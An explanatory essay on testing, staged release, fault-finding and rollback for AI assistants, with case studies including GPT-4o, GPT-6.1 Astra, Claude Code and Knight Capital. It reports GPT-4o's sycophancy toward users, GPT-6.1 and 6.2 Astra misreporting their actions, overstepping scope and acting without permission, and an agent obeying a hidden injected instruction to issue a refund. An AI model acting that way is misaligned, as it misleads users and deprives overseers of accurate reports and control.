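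Williams and colleagues made their worst prediction error on a behavior of GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Their replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. When they separated the sources of error, they found that the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live system, while out-of-date conversations mattered less. With a perfect copy of the live setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

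They also calculated what rates of misbehaviour their sample could rule out. With about 700,000 items, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.0004%. But they assumed that their audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Their threshold was therefore 0.00286%, almost seven times higher, or about 29 cases a day at a million conversations a day. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays.

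Nubank, a bank that uses AI agents for customer support in Brazil, simulates customers because replaying a single reply can't show how a customer would have responded to it. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that play customers with a given problem and manner, while other software intercepts the agent's tool calls and makes up plausible results. The bank compared new versions with the current one under a rule set in advance, and only those that passed went on to a live test.

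Nubank screened 29 configurations of models and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live test, the configuration it chose raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. This is good evidence that simulation can find better configurations, but weaker evidence about rare faults, because each configuration averaged only about 550 conversations and the simulated tools could not reveal faults in the bank's real tools. Some of the team work for the company that makes the simulator.

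### Telling a regression from noise

The same system can get different scores on the same test. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) describes giving one small Llama model the same 150 mathematics problems ten times in a day, at temperature 0.7. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Treating any three-point gap as a regression would have raised a false alarm in 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs. At temperature 0, the range shrank to 0.67 points because the answer to only one problem changed across five runs. These are one software consultancy's results for one small model, and other systems will have more or less noise, but a team can cheaply repeat the experiment on its own system.

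A paired comparison removes much of this noise by comparing the two versions' results on each problem before totaling them, so differences in difficulty between problems don't obscure the difference between versions. On Arnob's data, a paired test raised no false alarms in the 45 comparisons.

The shop's fall from 396 correct conversations to 391 shows why the totals are not enough. There were four failures in the first week and nine in the second. If the same four conversations failed both times and five more failed in the second week, all five changes were for the worse. If nothing had really changed, each of the five would have been as likely to get better as to get worse, and the chance of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. But if the four original failures now pass and nine other conversations fail, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as four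 better and nine worse about 27% of the time.

The totals are the same in both cases, but in the first the staff have five specific conversations to investigate. They can run each one another 20 times and read the answers. If all five are about faulty goods, they have probably found a real problem. In the second case, they may just be seeing borderline requests whose results vary from run to run.

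A test that raises few false alarms can still miss real regressions. Arnob estimated that one run of 150 problems could reliably detect only a change of about eight points. Running each problem five times reduced the detectable change to 3.6 points, and running 500 problems ten times each reduced it to 1.4. For the assistant, a fall from 99% to 98% would double the number of customers with a wrong refund. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the staff would need about 2,300 conversations per version if they tested each version on different conversations. Their test of 400 conversations is enough to catch a serious failure in common requests, but it could easily miss a doubling of a 1% error rate.

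### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

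OpenAI's engineers often test many small adjustments to training separately and then combine them into one model. This update combined changes intended to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback, among others. In reinforcement learning, engineers score a model's answers with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

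OpenAI believed that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding the model for thumbs-up clicks probably made the problem worse. The company had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no ablation results, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed.

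OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

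A covering array would not have helped, because OpenAI tested exactly the combination it released but didn't measure what had gone wrong. The A/B test was also less independent than it looked. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other signals of user approval, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more approval. A model that had learned to please its users would do well in such a test whether or not it served them well. Anthropic's evaluations similarly missed a prompt change that made Claude Code worse.

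OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was rough measurements or testers' opinions. It also said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Letting testers' unease stop a launch is potentially more useful than the sycophancy evaluations,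 which cover only one kind of fault, because testers may notice faults that nobody has written a test for. But managers may be reluctant to delay a product over something their colleagues can't measure when a competitor is about to release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite decision about a model that also looked better in some respects. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult.

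Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that OpenAI's new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported its actions correctly. The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. OpenAI told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

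The improvement and one of the regressions may have had the same cause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task "hits friction". An assistant that stops to ask before every step seems lazy and will finish fewer tasks than one that never asks. A score that counted only finished tasks would have rewarded the overstepping. The dishonesty is harder to excuse as a side effect of persistence. It also makes the overstepping worse, because users who get a false report may never learn that the model went too far.

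Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI had evaluations for the behaviour that regressed, and it acted on them. Jackson credited the company for this but argued that a private company should not make such decisions alone, because it has a financial incentive to have the best model on the market.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, suggests that the company does not insist on improvement in everything. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that the model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That too is a regression in honesty about its actions, though OpenAI presumably considered it less serious than the one in September. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell how much worse a model may get before the company holds it back.

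### Better on average, or no worse on anything that matters?

An average can rise while a small group of customers gets much worse service. Suppose 2% of the shop's refund requests involve gift vouchers. A new version raises accuracy on all other requests from 99% to 99.6% but lowers it on vouchers from 97% to 80%. Overall accuracy rises from 98.96% to 99.21%, even though one voucher customer in five gets the wrong refund. A representative test of 400 conversations would include only eight about vouchers, so the staff might not notice the drop.

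Requiring a new version to be no worse on anything sounds safer, but hardly any release would pass. Williams and colleagues measured nine kinds of disallowed content in real ChatGPT use across three successive updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Each update was better on some and worse on others. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, for example, replies that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000, while hateful ones rose from 17.8 to 39.0. (Some of these differences may reflect changes in what users asked.)

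Noise alone would also block many harmless releases. If the shop tests 20 measurements for a decline, each at the usual 5% threshold, a version no different from the old one will fail at least one test about 64% of the time, assuming the measurements are independent.

A more workable rule is to choose a few behaviours that must not get worse by more than a stated margin and judge the rest by their average. The shop might decide that the assistant may pay the wrong person in no more than one refund in 1,000, and accept a slightly less friendly tone in exchange for fewer wrong answers. Under the 3/n rule, the shop would then need to test 3,000 refunds and find no payment to the wrong person. It would not need that level of proof for a small change in tone. This approach protects only the behaviours on the list, which is the weakness GPT-4o exposed, so somebody also has to read ordinary conversations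 and be able to stop a release.

A system can also pass as a whole while one of its components is weak. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing one model with different sets of safeguards, including on requests about evading the screening meant to prevent biological misuse. With all its production safeguards, the system refused every such request. An early version without the separate filters rarely refused. The testers reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Testing only the complete system would have missed the fault, which would have become dangerous as soon as a later change weakened the filters.

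The assistant's staff should therefore test the complete combination to decide whether to release it. They should also test it with one protection switched off at a time to find out how much depends on each. If only the output filter stops dangerous advice, the staff need to know that before they change the filter.

### Staged release and time in service

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Like an A/B test, this tests the new version in the running system and limits how many people a fault can affect. If a service with a million conversations a day sends 1% of them to the new version, the new version handles 10,000 on the first day. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 will appear about ten times.

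The company learns about those ten only if somebody notices them. If d is the probability that a failure comes to the staff's attention, n conversations without a reported failure give an upper bound of

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If customers report one failure in 20, then 10,000 conversations without a complaint rule out only failure rates above 0.6%. The bound is much weaker for errors in the customer's favor. The shop's assistant once ran for six weeks without complaints while refunding delivery charges that the policy excludes. Suppose it handled 2,000 refunds a week and one customer in 1,000 would report being overpaid. Six weeks without complaints would then rule out only overpayment rates above 3/(12,000 × 0.001), or 25%. If staff instead spent an afternoon or two checking 300 randomly chosen refunds against the policy and found no errors, they could rule out error rates above 1%.

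Nubank's live measurements have a similar limitation. An agent that paid out too generously would probably raise both customer satisfaction and the share of people who never ask for a human. These measurements can show that customers prefer a version, but the bank needs other checks to find out whether the agent followed its policies.

The length of each stage also matters. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's update to everyone within two days, and its sycophancy became clear only two days after that. A slower rollout might have limited the harm if someone had been looking for sycophancy in the first group. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to all paying users. A few days are enough to find frequent, obvious faults, but not harm that builds up over weeks, such as a user's growing reliance on a flattering chatbot. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o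 episode that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A long record is better evidence than a short one, but mainly for the conditions the system encountered. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of the variation during a model's life, so we can't treat all of it as variation in an unchanged system.

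Frequent releases also keep any one combination from building up a long record. If each of the assistant's five components changes once a month, a combination lasts about six days on average. At 2,000 refunds a week, that is roughly 1,700 refunds, so even if the staff noticed every failure, a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about 0.2%. The staff can still count older evidence where the changed component can't affect the result. For example, years of experience with the refund tool's limit on amounts remain valid after a change of greeting. But after a prompt change, they have to restart most of the count for the model's decisions about who qualifies for a refund.

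## How is the change that caused a failure found?

Frequent releases also mean that a failure can have many possible causes. Suppose the shop changes its prompt, filter, index and refund tool in one month, and refunds start to go wrong at the end of it. Undoing all four changes may stop the wrong refunds, but the staff still won't know which change to repair. Anthropic had a larger version of this problem in the spring of 2026.

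### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early March, Anthropic began looking into complaints that its coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

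On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to try to make resuming old sessions cheaper. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well. As the model lost more of this record, it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

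On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. It removed the line on 20 April.

These changes affected different people at different times. The deletion of reasoning affected only people who returned to an idle session. It overlapped with the lower effort setting for twelve days, and none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. The result looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

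Two unrelated experiments helped to hide the bug from staff. One concerned message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug had already got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. (One of its serving bugs in 2025 had similarly come and gone depending on whether debugging tools were on.)

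The prompt line had passed several weeks of testing without a regression. During the investigation, staff ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Running more evaluations makes it more likely that one will show a bad score by chance, but a similar drop on two models is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, but doesn't say which ones.

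People outside Anthropic also had evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude had moved from studying code before editing it towards editing straight away. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had reverted the change.

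OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding tool, Codex, was less conclusive. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported no single large cause and blamed a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour. Fitch, an outside user, later traced one fault to a release of 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and reported it on 8 January 2026 (*Ghost in the Codex Machine*). The fault appeared only in release builds and on certain computer setups, and Fitch notes that it gave no obvious error message. It is unclear how many of the complaints this fault explains.

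### Splitting the set of changes

Programmers have a systematic way to search a set of changes. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, called it delta debugging. It starts from a baseline that works and a current version that fails:

1. Split the changes into two halves, and test the baseline with each half added.
2. If one half fails, split that half again and continue.
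3. If both halves pass, the failure needs something from each. Search each half in turn while keeping all of the other half in place.

Suppose the shop's new prompt tells the assistant to apply the longest period mentioned in the policy passages. The refreshed index now includes manufacturers' two-year guarantees. Either change is harmless alone, but together they make the assistant refund kettles bought a year ago. The shop has also changed its filter and refund tool, which have nothing to do with the fault. The search goes like this:

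| Test | Prompt | Filter | Index | Refund tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new | new | old | old | Passes |
| 2 | old | old | new | new | Passes |
| 3 | new | old | new | new | Fails |
| 4 | new | new | new | old | Fails |

Tests 1 and 2 show that neither half causes the failure alone. In Test 3, the staff keep the new index and tool and add only the new prompt. The failure returns, so the prompt is necessary. In Test 4, they keep the new prompt and filter and add only the new index. The failure returns again, so the index is necessary too. The staff have found the pair with four tests, although four changes allow 16 combinations. A fifth test, with only the new prompt and index, would confirm that the other two changes do not contribute.

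Many programmers instead use bisection, which repeatedly tests the middle release between the last good one and the first bad one. If the shop released the prompt first and the index two weeks later, the failure began with the index release. Bisection would find that release, but the staff might never suspect the prompt.

Ablation would have worked here. The staff could start from the current assistant, undo one change at a time, and find that undoing the change to either the prompt or the index stops the wrong refunds. But if the new prompt and the new refund tool each caused wrong refunds independently, undoing either one alone would leave the failure in place, and neither would appear to be a cause. Delta debugging finds one of them, and Zeller advises undoing it and running the search again.

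Ablation results also need careful interpretation when the parts removed are from a prompt, as when xAI identified three harmful instructions to Grok. A changed answer means that the model was using the removed text, but there may be nothing wrong with that text. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes an ablation of a word problem about a jigsaw puzzle, with five answers sampled for each missing part. Without the puzzle's size and the players' speeds, the model had nothing to calculate and guessed small numbers.

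The advantage of delta debugging grows with the number of changes. Zeller used it when a new release of GDB, a program for finding faults in other programs, stopped working with his graphical front end. The release had changed 178,000 lines, which he grouped into 8,721 changes. Testing each change separately would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging took 48 hours and 470 tests, or 20 hours and 289 tests when he kept related changes together. The failure came from a single line of text, in which GDB now wrote "argument list" instead of "arguments", and the front end could not read the new wording. The shop's finance script, which counts replies containing a fixed phrase, could break in the same way.

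When two changes cause a failure jointly, people may still want to know how much each contributed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that testing one change at a time gives contradictory answers, because the new prompt seems to cause the whole failure with the new index and none of it with the old one. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each change's effect over the orders in which the changes could be made. If the two changes raise the rate of wrong refunds from 2% to 6% only when combined, whichever comes second adds all four percentage points, so each gets an average of two. For a quick repair, though, the staff only need to know that undoing either change is enough.

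### Combinations that cannot run

Some combinations can't be judged as a pass or a fail. Suppose the new refund tool requires a reason for each return, and only the new prompt tells the model to supply one. Test 2 pairs the new tool with the old prompt, so the tool rejects every request. The staff would see no wrong refunds, but recording a pass would be a mistake because the assistant can't make any refunds at all.

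Zeller therefore allows a third result, "unresolved". If one half passes and the other can't run, his method keeps the working half and searches the other. Here it would keep the new prompt and filter and add the new index, and the system would issue wrong refunds again. The search would then stop, having identified only the index. To learn that the prompt matters too, the staff would have to test the new index with the old prompt and the old tool.

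If neither half can run, the method divides the changes into smaller groups, because a combination that differs only slightly from the old or current version is more likely to work. This can take many tests, and most of the first 457 in Zeller's slower GDB search were unresolved. Knowing which changes depend on each other avoids many of these tests. The shop's staff would see from the manifest column listing what each component has to match that they need to move the new prompt and refund tool together.

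### The cost of randomness

In these examples a combination either fails or it doesn't. A real assistant might get 2% of refunds wrong before the fault and 6% after it. A single conversation with the faulty combination would then go right 94% of the time, so the staff have to compare failure rates. The number of runs they need for each combination is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

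where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 6% and 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 370 runs on each side.

Detecting a small drop in a middling score takes far more tasks. Anthropic did not publish the scores behind its 3% drop, but if a score fell from 80% to 77%, the formula would require about 2,900 tasks for each version. Comparing the two versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

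The four tests in the delta debugging example, plus the baseline and the current assistant, make six combinations, which require about 2,200 conversations. The search has to detect the fault in both failing tests, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time if the tests are independent. False alarms in the passing tests lower the chance of finding the right pair to about 60%. With 620 runs for each combination, the power of each test rises from 80% to 95%, and the search succeeds about 86% of the time.

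The easiest remedy is to test on conversations in which the fault is common. Suppose one request in seven concerns something bought more than 30 days ago, and all the extra wrong refunds come from those requests. Their failure rate has risen from 2% to 30%. The formula then gives about 23 runs on each side, though it is less accurate for such small samples.

The staff can find those conversations by comparing results item by item, as with the fall from 396 correct conversations to 391. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes using this method to track which items are fixed and which are newly broken across successive versions of a prompt.

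Delta debugging can also shorten a failing test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) applies it to a lift dispatching system, a small rover and a robot arm, whose simulated tests gave different results from run to run. The method shortens a test in stages, running each shorter version 30 times to check that it fails about as often as the original and in a similar way. A faster variant runs most candidates once and repeats runs only when necessary. The shortened tests usually reproduced the failure more often than the originals.

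The shop could similarly cut a 20-message conversation down to the two messages that trigger a wrong refund. But 30 runs suit faults that occur often, because one that occurs in 6% of runs would appear only about twice and might not appear at all.

### Searching releases with unreliable tests

Plain bisection needs few tests because each one rules out about half the remaining releases. One misleading result therefore sends the rest of the search in the wrong direction. Johnston and Nickell (2021), in *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding*, proposed a system for Google that avoids repeating every test many times by using what is already known about how often a test fails by chance.

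*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) evaluated such a system on 13,600 test failures at Google. The system assigns a probability to each suspect change and to the possibility that no change caused the failure, and updates these probabilities after every run. About 40% of the failures had occurred by chance, and on these the system was clearly more accurate than bisection. When a change was responsible, the system identified the right one about 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for plain bisection.

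Their method assumes that a healthy version sometimes fails by chance but a faulty version never passes. This is reasonable when a bug causes the test to fail every time. The shop's faulty assistant passes 94% of the time, so the method would usually judge the faulty release healthy after the first test.

The program *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) drops that assumption. It treats the failure rates before and after the change as unknown and estimates them as it searches. After each run, it tests the version expected to give the most information. One of its examples is an AI evaluation whose pass rate has fallen from 95% to 75%.

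Such a search can be slow at the shop's failure rates. Suppose four releases are equally likely to have introduced the fault and, for simplicity, the staff know the failure rates with and without it. They test the second release, which contains the fault if either of the first two introduced it. One wrong refund raises the probability that one of those two introduced the fault from 50% to 75%, because a wrong refund is three times as likely with the fault as without it. One correct refund lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%, so it takes about 26 correct refunds to offset one wrong one.

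The search goes faster if it starts with a good guess. In *BISCEPTER*, Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) examined 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects and found that half the faulty changes lay in the most recent 0.69% of a project's history. Concentrating the search on the most likely parts of the history cut the number of tests by about 26% on average. They assumed that tests were reliable. The program by hauntsaninja also lets users specify which changes they suspect most.

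It still assumes that behaviour changed only once. In the Claude Code incident, three faults began and ended on different dates, so behaviour could have changed six times. Investigators would have had to group the complaints by cause before searching the releases.

### What each request's log has to hold

Operators can find the change that caused a failure only if the log records how the system handled each request. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a question-answering service whose answers get worse during the same two weeks in which its operators rebuilt the index with a new embedding model, tightened a guardrail and edited the prompt. By the time enough users have complained, the operators may have many more changes to consider.

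For the support assistant, each request's log would need:

| Log entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Versions of the prompt, index, refund tool, filter and settings | Comparing failure rates between versions |
| Model name and the provider's request number | Asking the provider which server answered |
| Software build and active experiments | Finding differences between staff and customers |
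| Full text sent to the model, and anything removed from it | Repeating the request |
| Every tool call and its result | Repeating the request without moving money |
| Time since the customer's previous message | Finding faults in resumed conversations |
| Whether the refund was right, for a random sample | Calculating failure rates |

The staff need to know which versions handled the request, since the manifest may list a prompt that one server has not yet loaded. They also need records of successful requests for comparison. If 80% of complaints come from customers on the new prompt, that is little evidence that the prompt is at fault when 80% of all customers are on it.

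It is easy to infer the wrong cause from logs alone. Sessions that people resume after an hour are probably longer and harder than others, so they might go wrong more often even without a bug. The staff can use the logs to pick out possible causes, but they should then test these by changing one thing at a time in a test copy.

A full log also lets engineers find where a single conversation went wrong. Shah describes a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The mistake was the decision to refund, even though the tool call moved the money. Asking another model to read the transcript and name the faulty step is unreliable. On one benchmark, the best such method identified the correct step about 14% of the time.

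Shah's program instead keeps everything before a chosen step, has the model redo that step and all later ones many times, and counts how many runs end badly. It looks for the last step where redoing it still changes the outcome. The program needs the exact prompt, tool descriptions and message history at every step, and dummy tools in place of real ones. Shah checked the method on small artificial examples with known answers, so its accuracy on real failures is uncertain. With a hosted model, the replay may not repeat the original actions, so the program reports how often it does.

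### Restoring before diagnosing

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as possible before looking for the root cause, and to save evidence such as logs as they do so. The assistant handles 2,000 refunds a week, so a rise in wrong refunds from 2% to 6% means about 11 more a day. If the staff undid one change at a time on the live system and checked every refund, collecting the 370 refunds needed for each comparison would take more than a day, and customers would keep getting wrong refunds in the meantime.

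Restoring the system before finding the cause destroys evidence. If the staff undo all four changes at once, the wrong refunds may stop without showing which change caused them. Restarting the assistant can empty a cache that held the faulty answers, and rebuilding the index can remove the passages that led to the model's errors. The provider may also update the hosted model before anyone reproduces the failure.

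The staff can save much of this in a few minutes. They should copy the manifest, index, caches and stored conversations, and keep the logs of some good and bad requests. If the harm is limited enough to allow a delay, they should also send the worst requests through the faulty combination 20 or 30 times, with a dummy refund tool, while the provider still serves the same model. They can then restore the old version and search for the change on the copy.

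Sometimes they can stop the harm without restoring anything. Google's advice includes disabling parts of a system, and the shop could hold every refund until a staff member approves it. The faulty assistant would keep producing refund requests under real conditions, but no money would go out by mistake. This takes staff time and delays refunds to honest customers, so it is more practical for a small shop over a day or two than for a service with a million conversations a day.

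Diagnosing first makes more sense when the fault is minor and easy to reverse, such as a clumsy greeting, or when the staff have no tested combination to restore. Going back to the old model with the new filter, for example, would let fifteen times as many unsafe answers through. Without a tested combination, the staff would do better to switch the assistant off or limit what it can do until they know which change to undo.

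## Does going back to the old configuration restore the old behaviour?

Restoring an old prompt may not restore the old behaviour if other parts of the system have changed since it was last used. Suppose the assistant's newest prompt makes it invent refund amounts. The shop keeps its prompts in a registry, where a label marks the version in use, so an engineer moves the label to last week's prompt and the assistant starts using it within a minute. But on Tuesday the payments team renamed the refund tool from "issue_refund" to "refunds.create", and last week's prompt still uses the old name. The assistant now either fails to make refunds or calls the tool with the most similar name, which might be one that issues store credit.

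*The Rollback That Couldn't*, a July 2026 post on tianpan.co, describes this failure with a tool called "lookup_order" that had become "orders.search". Different teams own an agent's prompt, tools and memory, so each team rolls back only its own part. Afterwards nobody can find the fault, because the current prompt works when the prompt team tries it with the current tools, and the tool calls are all valid when the platform team replays them. The opposite rollback fails too. If the platform team restores an old tool and leaves the prompt alone, the prompt's examples may use parameters that the old tool doesn't have, and the model keeps retrying until it runs out of attempts. The post names no company and gives no measurements, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce.

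Mixed configurations like these greatly outnumber tested ones. Even with only an old and a new version of each component, the shop has 32 combinations. If it has tested only the all-old and all-new ones, reverting a single component produces one of the other 30. Many of those would probably work, but the staff would be testing them on live customers.

### How one rollback can force another

Computer scientists found a version of this problem in programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. Each program saves its state now and then so it can go back after an error. Suppose the shop's order system saves at 12:00 and 13:00, and its warehouse system saves at 09:00, 12:30 and 13:30. The order system sends the warehouse system a message at 12:15, the warehouse system sends one back at 12:45, and the order system sends another at 13:15. At 13:40 the order system fails.

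1. The order system goes back to 13:00. It now has no record of its 13:15 message, but the warehouse's 13:30 copy includes that message.
2. The warehouse system therefore goes back to 12:30. It now has no record of its 12:45 message, which the order system's 13:00 copy includes.
3. The order system goes back to 12:00 and loses its record of the 12:15 message, which the warehouse's 12:30 copy includes.
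4. The warehouse system goes back to 09:00. The two had exchanged no messages before 12:00, so the process stops.

The order system has lost 100 minutes of work instead of 40, and the warehouse system has lost the whole day. Brian Randell named this the domino effect in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975). Velardi (1983) illustrates the same back-and-forth between two programs in *Recovery Blocks for Communicating*. Randell and Xu (2025) explain in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that, in the worst case, a single error can leave several interacting programs with no ability to recover.

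The latest set of mutually consistent saved points is called the recovery line. Here it is the order system's 12:00 copy and the warehouse's 09:00 copy. Randell's remedy was the "conversation", in which programs save their states before they start to exchange messages and finish only when all have passed their checks. If one fails, they all go back to their saved states. The shop could do much the same by releasing coupled components together and rolling them back together.

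### The assistant's recovery line

The shop can use the couplings between its components to work out a recovery line. Suppose it has saved these versions by the end of March. It replaced the old hosted model with the new one on 24 March, and the embedding model has not changed.

| Version | In use from | Works only with |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 12 | 3 March | Old model, refund tool 5.2 |
| Prompt 13 | 10 March | Old model, refund tool 6.0 |
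| Prompt 14 | 24 March | New model, refund tool 6.0 |
| Refund tool 5.2 | 3 March | Payment interface 8 |
| Refund tool 6.0 | 10 March | Payment interface 9 |
| Old filter | 3 March | Old model |
| New filter | 24 March | New model |
| Index 30 | 3 March | – |
| Index 31 | 26 March | – |

On 27 March the staff find a fault in prompt 14 and go back to prompt 13. That prompt works only with the old model, and the new filter works only with the new model. The staff therefore have to undo three changes instead of one, restoring the old model and the old filter along with the prompt. They keep refund tool 6.0, which already matches prompt 13, and index 31, since nothing in the table requires changing it. The recovery line is the old model, prompt 13, tool 6.0, the old filter and index 31.

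If the fault had been in prompt 13 as well, the staff would have had to go back to prompt 12, which still calls "issue_refund". That prompt needs refund tool 5.2, which in turn needs version 8 of the payment company's interface. If the payment company had switched that version off, the saved versions would have contained no recovery line, and the staff would have had to write a new prompt or restore the tool's old name.

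Programs that exchange messages can always go back to the beginning, and they have exactly one latest consistent set of saved points. Coupled components, however, may have no consistent set, or they may have several, such as one that keeps a newer prompt and another that keeps a newer tool.

The result also depends on the shop having recorded every coupling. Index 31 went live two days after the shop retired prompt 13, so nobody has run the two together. The table shows no coupling between them, but a prompt and an index that are harmless separately can still cause wrong refunds when combined, as with the two-year guarantees. The recovery line is consistent according to the table, but it is still a mixed configuration. The staff can test it first or restore index 30 too, which returns them to the combination that ran from 10 to 24 March.

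### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release, and one of its attempts to fix the fault made it worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and most of what follows comes from its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

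Knight's order router took a customer's "parent" order and sent it to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to stop Power Peg once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the router and didn't retest Power Peg.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, so that the flag would have only its new meaning. From 27 July it installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

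The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping because the counter was gone. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and flagged orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

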